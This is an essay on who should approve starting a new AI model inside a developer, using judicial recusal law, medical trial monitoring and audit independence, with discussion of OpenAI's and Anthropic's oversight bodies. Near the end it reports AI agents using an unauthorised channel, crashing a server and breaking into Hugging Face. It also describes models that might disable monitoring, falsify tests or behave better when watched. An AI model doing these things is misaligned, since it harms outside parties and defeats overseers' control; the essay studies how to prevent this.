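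The Court asked whether the arrangement might tempt an ordinary person in the mayor's position to convict without enough proof. It accepted that many mayors would not let $12 sway them. Because the test concerns the position rather than the person, a company can apply it without accusing anyone of dishonesty. The Court also allowed that some interests are too small to matter, such as the fraction of a cent a city judge gains as a taxpayer when the city collects a $20 fine.

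A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a conviction stand because the mayor who tried the case had little executive power and received the same salary whether or not he convicted. For safety staff, a fixed salary resembles the second mayor's, while a bonus for putting a model into service on time resembles the $12. Shares are also closer to the $12, since their value may rise if the model starts on Monday. But a salary is neutral only if managers can't cut it when they dislike the staff's answer, and Boeing's managers were able to cut it.

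### Choosing one's own judge

In 2002 a West Virginia jury found that the coal company A. T. Massey owed the businessman Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, then spent about $3 million to help the lawyer Brent Benjamin win a seat on the court that would hear the appeal, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won with 53% of the vote, refused three times to step aside from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

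Benjamin had examined his own motives and found no bias. The US Supreme Court did not dispute this in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), but it observed that a judge makes such an inquiry in private, may misread the motives at work, and reaches a result that no one else can easily check. The Court therefore applied an objective test of whether the average judge in that position would be likely to be neutral or whether the risk of bias was too high. It held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have stepped aside. The majority compared Blankenship's spending to choosing the judge in one's own case.

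The Monday company has a version of this problem if its chief executive appoints the safety officer and can dismiss them. Even an officer who owned no shares and had no part in building the model would owe the job to someone who wants the model running. Timing also matters. Blankenship spent the money when the appeal was foreseeable, and the Court called that timing critical. A safety officer with a fixed term who took the job years ago would raise less doubt than one whom the chief executive picked last month with this model in mind.

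The four dissenters thought the majority's test too vague, and Chief Justice John Roberts listed 40 questions that it left open. Their complaint is fair, and it would be stronger inside a company, which has no earlier rulings to consult and may have to decide over a weekend. A general promise that anyone with "a serious risk of bias" will step aside would leave too much to the judgment of the people it is meant to remove.

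### Judging one's own earlier work

A judge can be disqualified without having a financial interest in the case. In the 1950s, Michigan law let a judge act as a "one-man grand jury" and question witnesses in secret about possible crimes. One judge who did this charged two witnesses with contempt, then tried and convicted them himself. The Supreme Court set the convictions aside in *In re Murchison* (1955), partly because it thought the judge had probably relied on his own impressions of the secret session, which the defence could not test by cross-examination.

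Ronald Castille had played a much smaller part in the case he later judged. As district attorney of Philadelphia in the 1980s, he approved a subordinate's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost 30 years later, a lower court found that the trial prosecutor had withheld evidence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The prosecution appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice. He refused without explanation to step aside or to let the full court decide whether he should (Indiana Courts, 2016). He joined the decision to reinstate the death sentence and retired two weeks later.

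In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a judge may not hear a case after significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision about it. Castille's approval met that standard, although Pennsylvania argued that it had been a brief administrative act. The majority reasoned, in a passage quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2016), that Castille would find it hard not to read a finding of misconduct as criticism of his old office and his own leadership. The Court also held that Williams deserved a new hearing whether or not Castille's vote had been decisive, since one judge can influence the others.

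*Williams* is the closest of these cases to self-review at an AI developer. The head of research and the engineers who built the safeguards would clearly have to recuse themselves from Monday's decision. A chief executive who had approved training the model would probably have to as well, even if that approval took only a few minutes. A finding that the model is too dangerous to use would imply that someone spent a great deal of money on the wrong thing.

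*Murchison* raises a more awkward problem. The case for letting developers decide depends on what their staff learned by watching the model in training, but courts treat a judge's private knowledge of the facts as a reason to remove the judge. They want that knowledge to come from a witness, whom others can question. Under that rule, the lead tester's doubts about the three-week-old results would go into a written statement that the head of research could answer. But some of what experienced staff know is hard to write down, and a company that follows the courts will lose part of it.

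### The federal rule on small holdings

Congress has set recusal rules for federal judges that are stricter and more definite than the Constitution requires. Under section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a judge must step aside from any case in which the judge's impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". The section also lists particular grounds for recusal, including personal knowledge of disputed facts, earlier work on the matter as a lawyer, and a financial interest in one of the parties held by the judge, the judge's spouse or a minor child living at home.

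A financial interest means ownership "however small", so a single share is enough. Judges must keep track of what they own. The parties cannot waive any of the listed grounds, even if they all trust the judge. Setting the threshold at zero avoids arguments about how much ownership is too much, though it looks excessive for a judge with $50 of stock in a huge company.

The rule has practical exceptions. A judge may own part of a mutual fund that holds the company's shares if the judge doesn't help manage the fund. Lending a company money is also treated differently from owning part of it. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes a judge who could stay on a case despite owning debentures (loans that pay interest) in two companies involved in it, although one share of either company would have disqualified him. A judge who discovers a shareholding after doing substantial work on a case can usually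 sell it and carry on, unless the outcome could substantially affect its value.

Applied to the Monday example, the ban on shares and the ban on judging one's own work remove different people.

| Who | If no one with shares may decide | If no one may judge their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Leaves | Leaves |
| Safety testers | Leave | Can stay if they did not help to build the model or its safeguards |
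| Engineers who built the safeguards | Leave | Leave |
| Safety officer | Leaves | Can stay |
| Chief executive | Leaves | Leaves if they approved the training |
| Directors | Only those without shares can stay | Can stay |
| Trustees | Can stay | Can stay |

The first rule empties the room. Apart from any directors without shares, it leaves only the trustees.

### When everyone has a stake

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may hear a case if every other available judge has the same conflict, since otherwise nobody could hear it. In *Evans v. Gore* (1920), the US Supreme Court ruled on whether the government could tax the salaries of federal judges, although its own members were federal judges. Even in *Dimes*, the Lords treated Lord Chancellor Cottenham's formal enrolment of the earlier decree as valid despite his conflict, because Dimes could not appeal without it.

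The necessity exception applies only when nobody else can act, so an AI developer could make only a weak claim to it by arguing that everyone who understands the model owns shares. In *Tumey*, the Supreme Court did not let the mayor rely on the exception, because other judges without a stake were available. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), it upheld a finding that a state board of optometrists was unfit to hear a case, even though this disqualified every member. The members all had a stake because they had private practices and were trying to bar optometrists who worked for companies, about half of those in the state.

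A developer also creates its own necessity by choosing to pay its safety staff in shares, whereas federal judges who decide a tax case do not choose how they are paid. Before any particular model is ready, the company could instead arrange to pay a few of these staff entirely in cash, with any deferred pay owed as a fixed debt, like the debentures. Someone who is owed a fixed sum gains little from a faster research programme but could lose the money if a disaster ruined the company, so this stake might even favour caution.

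Paying some staff in cash instead of shares would be expensive, because people who expect the shares to multiply in value would want a great deal of cash in return. The best candidates might still prefer a job with shares. Staff who already hold shares may be unable to sell them over a weekend, particularly if the company is private. Cash pay also wouldn't remove their loyalty to colleagues or their hope of promotion. But the company would have a few people who understand the model and could take part in the decision without a direct financial interest in it.

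The trustees could decide instead, even though they might not understand the model as well as the testers do. Judges without engineering degrees decide disputes about bridges and patents after hearing expert witnesses. But judges hear experts from both sides, so the trustees would need to hear the case for delay from someone whose job is to make it.

Trustees might be biased too, as Vermeule would point out. In 1999 the House of Lords set aside its own ruling on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was an unpaid director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had joined the case. The Independent reported that no one alleged he was actually biased. A trustee who believes the world will be safer if this company stays ahead of its competitors has a comparable commitment. A trustee who loses nothing from a delay could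 err in the other direction and ask for four more weeks every time. Neither problem is as serious as a large shareholding, but the company would do well to write down in advance what evidence is enough to start a model.

### Separating those who build from those who approve

Requiring recusal of anyone who owns shares in the developer would exclude most of its staff from decisions about a model's safety. Separation of functions would exclude only those who helped build the model, and every large company has staff who did not.

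The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how American federal agencies make formal decisions. Under section 554(d), an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a "factually related" one, or advise those who do, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official who presides over the hearing may not work under the investigators' supervision or consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part.

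In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced this separation against the immigration service. In deportation cases, the same inspector would question the immigrant, present the government's evidence and draft the proposed decision. Agencies can divide such work without hiring a second organisation. In Minnesota licensing cases, one assistant attorney general commonly argues for the agency's staff while another advises the board that decides, according to Mitchell Hamline's *MAP Chapter 3.7* (2015).

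A developer could adopt most of this within days. The head of research would make a written request and could argue for it in a meeting with the testers present, but could not call the safety officer privately to argue that the testers are being too careful. The officer would not report to the head of research. The testers would give evidence, and others would weigh it. The testers could still block a start until they have finished their work, because withholding an assessment is different from approving the model.

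Because each new model builds on the methods, and often on the data and code, of the previous one, a strict reading of "factually related" would exclude nearly every senior engineer from every later decision. A company would probably have to limit the rule to people who worked on the model in question or on its safeguards.

The Act also has two exemptions that complicate the comparison with AI, although the reasons for them apply less well to AI developers. The separation rule doesn't apply to applications for initial licences, and permission to start a new model looks a lot like an initial licence. The whole section also leaves out decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests, and much of the evidence for starting a model comes from tests. Initial licensing often involves technical judgment rather than an accusation, so Congress let agencies draw on all their experts. But a licensing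 agency, unlike an AI developer, does not own the product. A test can replace a hearing when its result is clear, but the Monday testers' results need interpretation because most of them come from an older version of the model.

### Why the Supreme Court let one board investigate and decide

The Constitution requires less separation than the Act. Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, on suspicion of practising under another name, among other things. It then planned a hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975).

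The Court began from a presumption that officials are honest. This presumption is fairly easy to overcome when the objection is to a decision-maker's financial interest, but much harder when it is only to the combination of roles. The justices pointed out that judges routinely combine roles in a similar way. A judge who finds probable cause and signs an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial and acquit. The acquittal does not mean the warrant was a mistake, because the trial brings out more evidence. Larkin would likewise have the chance to answer the board's case at the hearing. The Court also noted that agencies differ too much in structure for a single rule to suit them all.

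The Court in *Withrow* relied on a hearing at which the other side could speak, so the case gives less support than it first appears to for a developer that lets the same people test and approve a model. On Monday there is no other side, because the people whom the model might harm do not know that it exists. Unless the company assigns someone to argue against the start, the decision-makers may never hear the evidence that could change their minds.

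The Court also distinguished Larkin's case from one in which officials review their own earlier decision. It said that when the law requires a review, someone other than the original decision-maker must carry it out. In its next full risk report, Anthropic must explain whether an earlier internal deployment still looks reasonable, and the two executives who approve such reports may also have approved the deployment. This is much closer to officials reviewing their own decision than to what the Court allowed in Larkin's case.

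The Wisconsin board had already changed its practice in response to the lower court. It assigned one member to investigate each new case and kept the other members out of it until the hearing. A small board of practising doctors did this without new staff, so a company with thousands of employees would struggle to argue that separation is impractical.

### Is the chief executive like an agency head?

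Congress exempted agency heads from the separation rule. LSU Law's *Agency Head* explains that they have so many duties that it may be impossible to isolate them from a case. Someone has to be responsible for the whole agency, including its investigators and its judges. A chief executive is similarly responsible to the board for the whole company, and could claim the same exemption.

The comparison fails because the Monday chief executive has a personal financial interest in the decision. An agency head receives the same government salary however a case turns out, and the exemption does not excuse one who has such an interest. Agency heads also usually decide on a written record, and the losing party can often challenge the decision in court.

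A chief executive who sold every share in the company would still have a conflict of interest. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered another Ohio mayor who tried traffic cases. The mayor kept none of the money, but was responsible for the village's finances, and fines and fees from the mayor's court supplied between 37% and 51% of its revenue in each year from 1964 to 1968. The majority held that this responsibility alone could tempt a mayor to convict. Two dissenting justices would have looked for bias case by case, since the mayor had no direct financial stake. A chief executive without shares likewise has to raise money and keep the company ahead of its competitors.

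Monroeville's defendants could get a new trial in another court. The majority said that the defendants were still entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial, and that a possible reversal would not reduce the incentive to convict. This counts against letting the directors and trustees review a model only after it has started running, even if they are impartial. A court can refund a fine, but a later review may not be able to undo what several hundred copies of a model did in the meantime.

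The chief executive is therefore more like the mayor of Monroeville than the exempt agency head. A recused chief executive could still ask for the model, argue for it and order it to stop, and would give up only the power to approve the start. Sam Altman's departure from OpenAI's safety committee shows that a chief executive can step back from at least part of the process.

### Who decides that someone must leave

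A recurring weakness of recusal in these cases is that judges decide whether they themselves are fit to judge, which is a small instance of judging one's own cause. Benjamin ruled on his own recusal three times, and Castille would not let his colleagues rule on his. Justices of the US Supreme Court also decide for themselves, and *Disqualifications for Interest of Lower Federal Court Judges*, an older law review article, observed that they seldom recorded their reasons. The code of conduct that the Court adopted in 2023 left the decision with each justice.

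A company can avoid some of this more easily than a court can. It knows who owns its shares and who worked on which model, so before anyone asks for a start date, it can list the people who must recuse themselves. The trustees could settle disputed cases, such as an engineer who spent two days on the safeguards.

It also matters who chooses the replacements. During the West Virginia appeal, two of Benjamin's colleagues stepped aside, one after photographs appeared of him on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other apparently because he had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose their replacements. The two new judges voted on opposite sides, and the court again overturned the award by a single vote. If the safety officer steps aside on Friday afternoon, someone will have to name a substitute before Monday,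 and under most companies' rules that would be the chief executive.

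## The case for a committee with no stake: ethics boards and trial monitoring in medicine

A company with a standing committee would have appointed the members months earlier, before anyone knew which model they would judge, so it wouldn't have to look for a substitute on a Friday afternoon. None of the members would gain from a Monday start. The committee could make the decision itself, or leave it with the chief executive and hold a veto.

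Medicine has long used committees with no stake in the outcome because clinical researchers are in much the same position as AI developers. The researchers understand a new treatment better than anyone else, they usually believe in it, and some own part of the company that will sell it, while other people bear most of the risk. An ethics board therefore decides whether a trial may start, and a data monitoring committee follows the results and advises whether the trial should continue.

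### Permission to start

In the United States, an ethics board (officially an institutional review board) must approve most medical trials before the first patient joins. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. They read the research plan and the consent form, and ask whether the researchers have kept the risks as low as they reasonably can and whether the likely benefits justify the risks that remain. The board can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and it can suspend a study already running.

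Federal rules bar an ethics board member with a conflicting interest from taking part in the review, except to provide information the board requests. An AI company could copy this rule almost word for word.

A second, equally useful rule lets hospital or university officials block a study that the board has approved, but not approve one that it has refused.

Most members of a university's ethics board work for the university, which wants the grants and prestige that research brings, and the rules require only one member from outside the university. A committee with no stake in approval may also have too little reason to hurry, and researchers complain that boards harm future patients by delaying useful studies.

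### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled it. In 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial could not cure him, but it might lead to a treatment for babies with the severe form. On 13 September doctors injected him with a modified virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later of a massive immune reaction.

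James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that paid for part of the institute's research and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in the company. A university committee had examined the arrangement years earlier and imposed conditions. Wilson did not treat the patients, and the ethics board had approved the trial.

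The Food and Drug Administration later found that earlier patients had suffered liver reactions serious enough that, under the trial's own rules, the researchers should have halted it. It also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high for him to take part. The institutions settled with the government in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing, and nobody proved that the shares had affected any decision. Still, the people running the trial judged for themselves whether it had reached its written limits. An AI company could make the same mistake if a committee approved the start of a project but the head of research then decided whether anything had gone wrong.

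### A gel that did not exist

Many drug companies use commercial ethics boards, which charge a fee for each review. These boards have no stake in the treatment, but they need customers. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested three such boards with a fictitious study. Its staff invented a company and a product called Adhesiabloc, a gel to reduce scarring that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation.

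Two boards rejected the study as too risky. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously without noticing that the company did not exist. Coast said it was the victim of a fraud, but it stopped approving new studies under pressure from the FDA and closed soon afterwards.

Three boards are too few to tell how common such failures were. But an applicant needs only one approval, and a company refused by two boards can try a third. An AI developer with a single standing committee could not shop around this way, but its chief executive could get much the same result by choosing agreeable members or by not renewing the term of anyone who says no.

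### How a data monitoring committee works

An ethics board mostly judges a trial's plan. Large trials of treatments for serious diseases usually also have a data monitoring committee, a group outside the sponsor (the drug company or public body responsible for the trial) that sees the results as they come in. The usual procedure has seven steps.

1. Before the trial begins, the sponsor appoints a few doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. They should not work for the sponsor, treat patients in the trial or have a significant financial interest in the result. The sponsor pays them for their time, whatever they recommend.
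2. The sponsor and the members agree on a charter. It sets out when the committee will look at the data and which results would lead it to recommend stopping.
3. A computer assigns each patient at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which.
4. A statistician who has no part in running the trial holds the key and prepares a report comparing the groups.
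5. The committee meets the sponsor in an open session to discuss recruitment and the quality of the data. The sponsor's people then leave, and the members study the unblinded comparison in a closed session.
6. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If the answer is to continue, it normally gives no figures.
7. The sponsor decides. It can reject the advice, but it would have to defend that choice to regulators and ethics boards.

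The sponsor does not see the comparison because early results can change how people behave. Doctors who hear that a drug seems to be working may stop giving patients the placebo, and managers may be tempted to change what the trial measures. Early results are also often wrong. In 2015 Orexigen, which made the weight-loss drug Contrave, used a patent filing to disclose results from the first quarter of a heart safety trial. Patients on the drug had suffered 41% fewer heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12%, well within the range of chance. The researchers ended the trial early because the disclosure had compromised it, and it remained unclear whether the drug was safe for the heart.

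Committees have also caught harms that experts missed. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. A large federal trial tested this, and in April 1989 its monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs. Of the patients taking them, 7.7% had died, compared with 3.0% on placebo.

### A stopping rule fixed in advance

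A committee that checks trial data repeatedly is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Researchers commonly call a difference between a drug and placebo significant if a useless drug would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a committee applies that test at five points during a trial and stops at the first significant result, it will declare a useless drug different from placebo about 14% of the time.

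In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule that makes stopping a trial very hard at first and gradually easier. It uses a number called z, the difference between the groups divided by the variation expected from chance. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the committee stops the trial at look k if z reaches 2.04 × √(5/k).

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 2,000 patients, half on the drug and half on placebo, and at every interim check of the data, 21% of the drug group and 29% of the placebo group have died.

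| Look | Patients so far | z needed to stop | Chance of such a z from a useless drug | z in this trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 1.85 |
| 2 | 800 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 2.61 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 3.20 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.28 | 2.3% | |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.04 | 4.1% | |

At the second look, 84 patients have died on the drug and 116 on placebo. That difference would be significant in an ordinary test, since z is above 1.96, but z has not passed the stopping boundary, so the committee lets the trial continue. At the third look, the death rates are the same but there are more patients, so z passes the boundary and the committee recommends stopping the trial 800 patients early.

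Members can depart from the stopping boundary if they have a good reason. It is useful because they agreed on it before they knew whom it would disappoint. Many committees also require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because protecting patients takes less proof than changing how doctors treat a disease.

### Vioxx and a chairman with shares

Merck's VIGOR trial compared the company's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial mainly tested whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, and it was. But in November 1999 the monitoring committee learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or developed serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the groups were of equal size, that difference has a z-score of about 3.5. The committee let the trial continue and asked Merck to prepare a plan for analysing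 the heart data.

NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chairman and his wife owned about $70,000 of Merck stock, and that he agreed to become a paid consultant for the company around the time the trial ended. The rule for federal judges would have disqualified him for owning even one share.

The decision to continue VIGOR was defensible. A committee that watches many kinds of harm will see some large differences by chance, and naproxen might have been protecting the heart, which no one could check because the trial had no placebo group. Merck argued for the naproxen explanation for years. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after the monitoring committee of a different, placebo-controlled trial recommended stopping that trial. An outsider can't tell whether VIGOR's chairman gave Merck the benefit of the doubt as a scientist or as a shareholder. A stopping rule for heart problems, written before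 the trial, would have reduced that doubt about his motives.

### The board that OpenAI and Microsoft shared

AI companies have set up committees too. One of the first was a joint deployment safety board, on which OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, were to review new models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the review. When the *New York Times* reported this in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it and added that the board had later approved the tests.

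The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one. The joint board had no chance to judge the other two features, so its judgment wasn't at fault. A committee that relies on others to bring it cases can't review the ones it isn't sent.

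### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman, the chief executive, as a member, so he helped to check his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. A public benefit corporation is a company that pursues a stated mission alongside profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides that the committee will stay inside the nonprofit and have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when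 OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On these matters, its members may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.

The nonprofit's board appoints the committee's members. The chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. Under the terms reported in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025), the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, were not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Since he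 said this publicly on joining, he is unlikely to approve everything.

Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. He said the company had not pushed back. The testimony appears in a September update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. His testimony is the best evidence that a committee at an AI company can delay a model, though the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long or why.

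The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff of their own. The committee could probably fix this, because the California agreement gives the nonprofit's board the last word on what resources it reasonably needs from the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told the members about the earlier incidents that led up to the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warned the committee in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. The letter gives one side of a disputed dismissal. OpenAI's committee relies largely on what managers and worried employees pass on, whereas a monitoring committee in medicine gets its figures from a statistician whose job is to supply them.

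The committee's members may still have financial conflicts of interest. The California agreement requires conflict-of-interest policies but sets no rule on members' pay and does not forbid them to own shares. The nonprofit owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion. Its directors are in roughly the position of the mayor of Monroeville, who kept none of the fines but had to balance the village's budget. Most of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

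The main difficulty for Monday's model is the wording of the committee's powers. The agreement refers to overseeing "model development and deployment" but also to halting "the release of models". OpenAI has not published how it interprets these terms, so it is unclear whether a model kept inside the company would need the committee's approval.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees come closer to the medical ideal of members with nothing to gain, because they aren't allowed to have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Trust, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When a term ends, the company can't vote out a trustee who disagrees with it, but the trustees do consult it about new members.

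Trustees can still hope for a job at Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but it raises the same doubt as the VIGOR chairman's consulting contract. Anthropic could remove that doubt by agreeing not to hire trustees for some years after they leave.

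The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, currently four of seven. It does this through a special class of stock, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share sale. The company's founders control the vote for the other three. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out, so they cannot block a project the way a hospital's ethics board can refuse a trial. They could replace directors who tolerated a reckless chief executive, but that takes far longer than a weekend.

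Anthropic has given the trustees a somewhat larger role with individual models. Since April 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the version before last have entitled them to receive regular briefings and approve the choice of outside reviewers, in addition to their right to request a review. They can veto only risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

The Trust's known decisions are mostly appointments, such as that of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board in April 2026. It has not always filled seats quickly. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted in October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the Trust's appointees had no majority during those months, and the chief executive could break most ties.

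Shareholders can also change the Trust without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October its members were the heads of a global health organisation and a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They are distinguished and have no stake, but none specialises in AI safety, whereas a trial monitoring committee would not meet without a statistician. Christiano, one of the first trustees, is an AI safety specialist.

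OpenAI's committee therefore has more power to stop a model, while Anthropic's Trust is more independent of the company's financial interests. It is not clear that either must approve a new model before the company starts using it internally.

### What a stopping rule would look like on Monday

A rule fixed in advance might have changed the course of OpenAI's troubles in the summer of 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, staff traced suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a security test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Each decision may have seemed reasonable to people who had work waiting. A rule written in the spring could have required all tests to stop if agents communicated through a channel they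 weren't supposed to have, and to restart only with the committee's agreement.

For the Monday model, a committee might agree with the company on something like this:

- The model starts with 20 copies instead of several hundred, on work that staff can undo.
- An analyst who reports to the committee reads the monitoring logs and presents them after one day, three days, one week, two weeks and four weeks. The number of copies rises only after a clean report.
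- One confirmed attempt to disable the monitoring, get into a forbidden network or falsify a test result stops every copy.
- The analyst, and not the head of research, decides whether such an attempt has occurred. Only the committee can allow a restart.

The lead tester would get the four weeks, and the head of research would get some use of the model in the meantime.

This rule is the opposite of O'Brien and Fleming's, which makes it hard to stop a trial early in order to guard against excitement over a drug that doesn't work. People know least about a new model in its early days, so stopping should be easiest then. Blinding doesn't carry over from drug trials either, because the researchers will see for themselves how well the model works.

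Counting incidents is not enough to guard against rare disasters. If a model completes n tasks without an incident, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in n. If 20 copies each do 100 tasks a day for three days without an incident, they have completed 6,000 tasks, and the rate is probably below 1 in 2,000. But 300 copies would do 30,000 tasks a day, so that rate would still allow up to 15 incidents daily. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take 300 copies 100 days without an incident. The calculation also assumes that the monitoring catches every incident and that the model doesn't behave better when watched. A rule for rare disasters therefore has to be based on warning signs, such as a single attempt to switch off the monitoring.

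Anthropic has given serious reasons to distrust fixed rules. In October 2024 it stopped committing to tests specified in advance, because such tests may miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. OpenAI had a different problem, because its framework called for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level but left the safeguards for that level to a later update. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI had not issued the update and had to work out the safeguards as it went.

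Trial sponsors also have to revise their plans. They can do so freely until someone has seen the results by treatment group. After that, they have to justify any change to regulators, who will suspect them of changing the plan to suit the results. An AI company could likewise rewrite its stopping rule for the next model whenever it learns something, but it would need the committee's consent to change the rule for a model that is already running.

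## The case for hired outside auditors: independence rules in accounting

A stopping rule is useful only if the monitoring is running. OpenAI had not switched on its new monitoring for the model that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's bioweapon filters skipped contractors' conversations for about 11 months. A part-time committee would probably miss gaps like these, because its members read what staff and systems send them and can't easily tell what is missing.

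Company directors can't count the goods in every warehouse or trace thousands of invoices themselves, so a public company, one whose shares anyone can buy, hires an outside accounting firm to examine its books. An AI developer could likewise hire an external auditor to check its claims and controls against a standard. Accounting firms routinely see the confidential records of competing companies, so the need to protect confidential information need not rule this out.

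The weakness of hiring outside auditors is that the company pays the people who check it. Accountants deal with this through independence standards, written rules on which ties and payments disqualify an auditor. The American rules became much stricter in 2002, after one of the world's largest accounting firms approved the accounts of a company that was hiding its debts.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

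Arthur Andersen had audited Enron, an energy trading company, for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit work in the 1990s, so it was partly auditing its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

Enron moved debts and bad investments into partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer. The accounting rules of the time let a company leave such a partnership off its books if, among other things, outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital. Some of Enron's partnerships failed even that test. (Andersen said that Enron had withheld information about one of the most important.)

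In February 2001, 14 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email recording the meeting, the fees could reach $100 million a year. The partners considered whether such large fees would make them look less independent, decided that the kind of work mattered more than the amount, and kept the client. A few weeks later, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass was an in-house specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

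That November Enron cut its reported profits for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen's staff had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm was left.

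Nobody can prove that the fees caused Andersen's failure. Many large companies then paid their auditors more for other services than for the audit, and most of them did not collapse. Enron supplied only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9.3 billion, too little to justify risking the reputation on which the firm's business depended. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston office and for the partner in charge of the account. As at Boeing, the people making the decisions had more immediate reasons to be less careful than the organisation's interests required.

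### Five threats to an auditor's judgment

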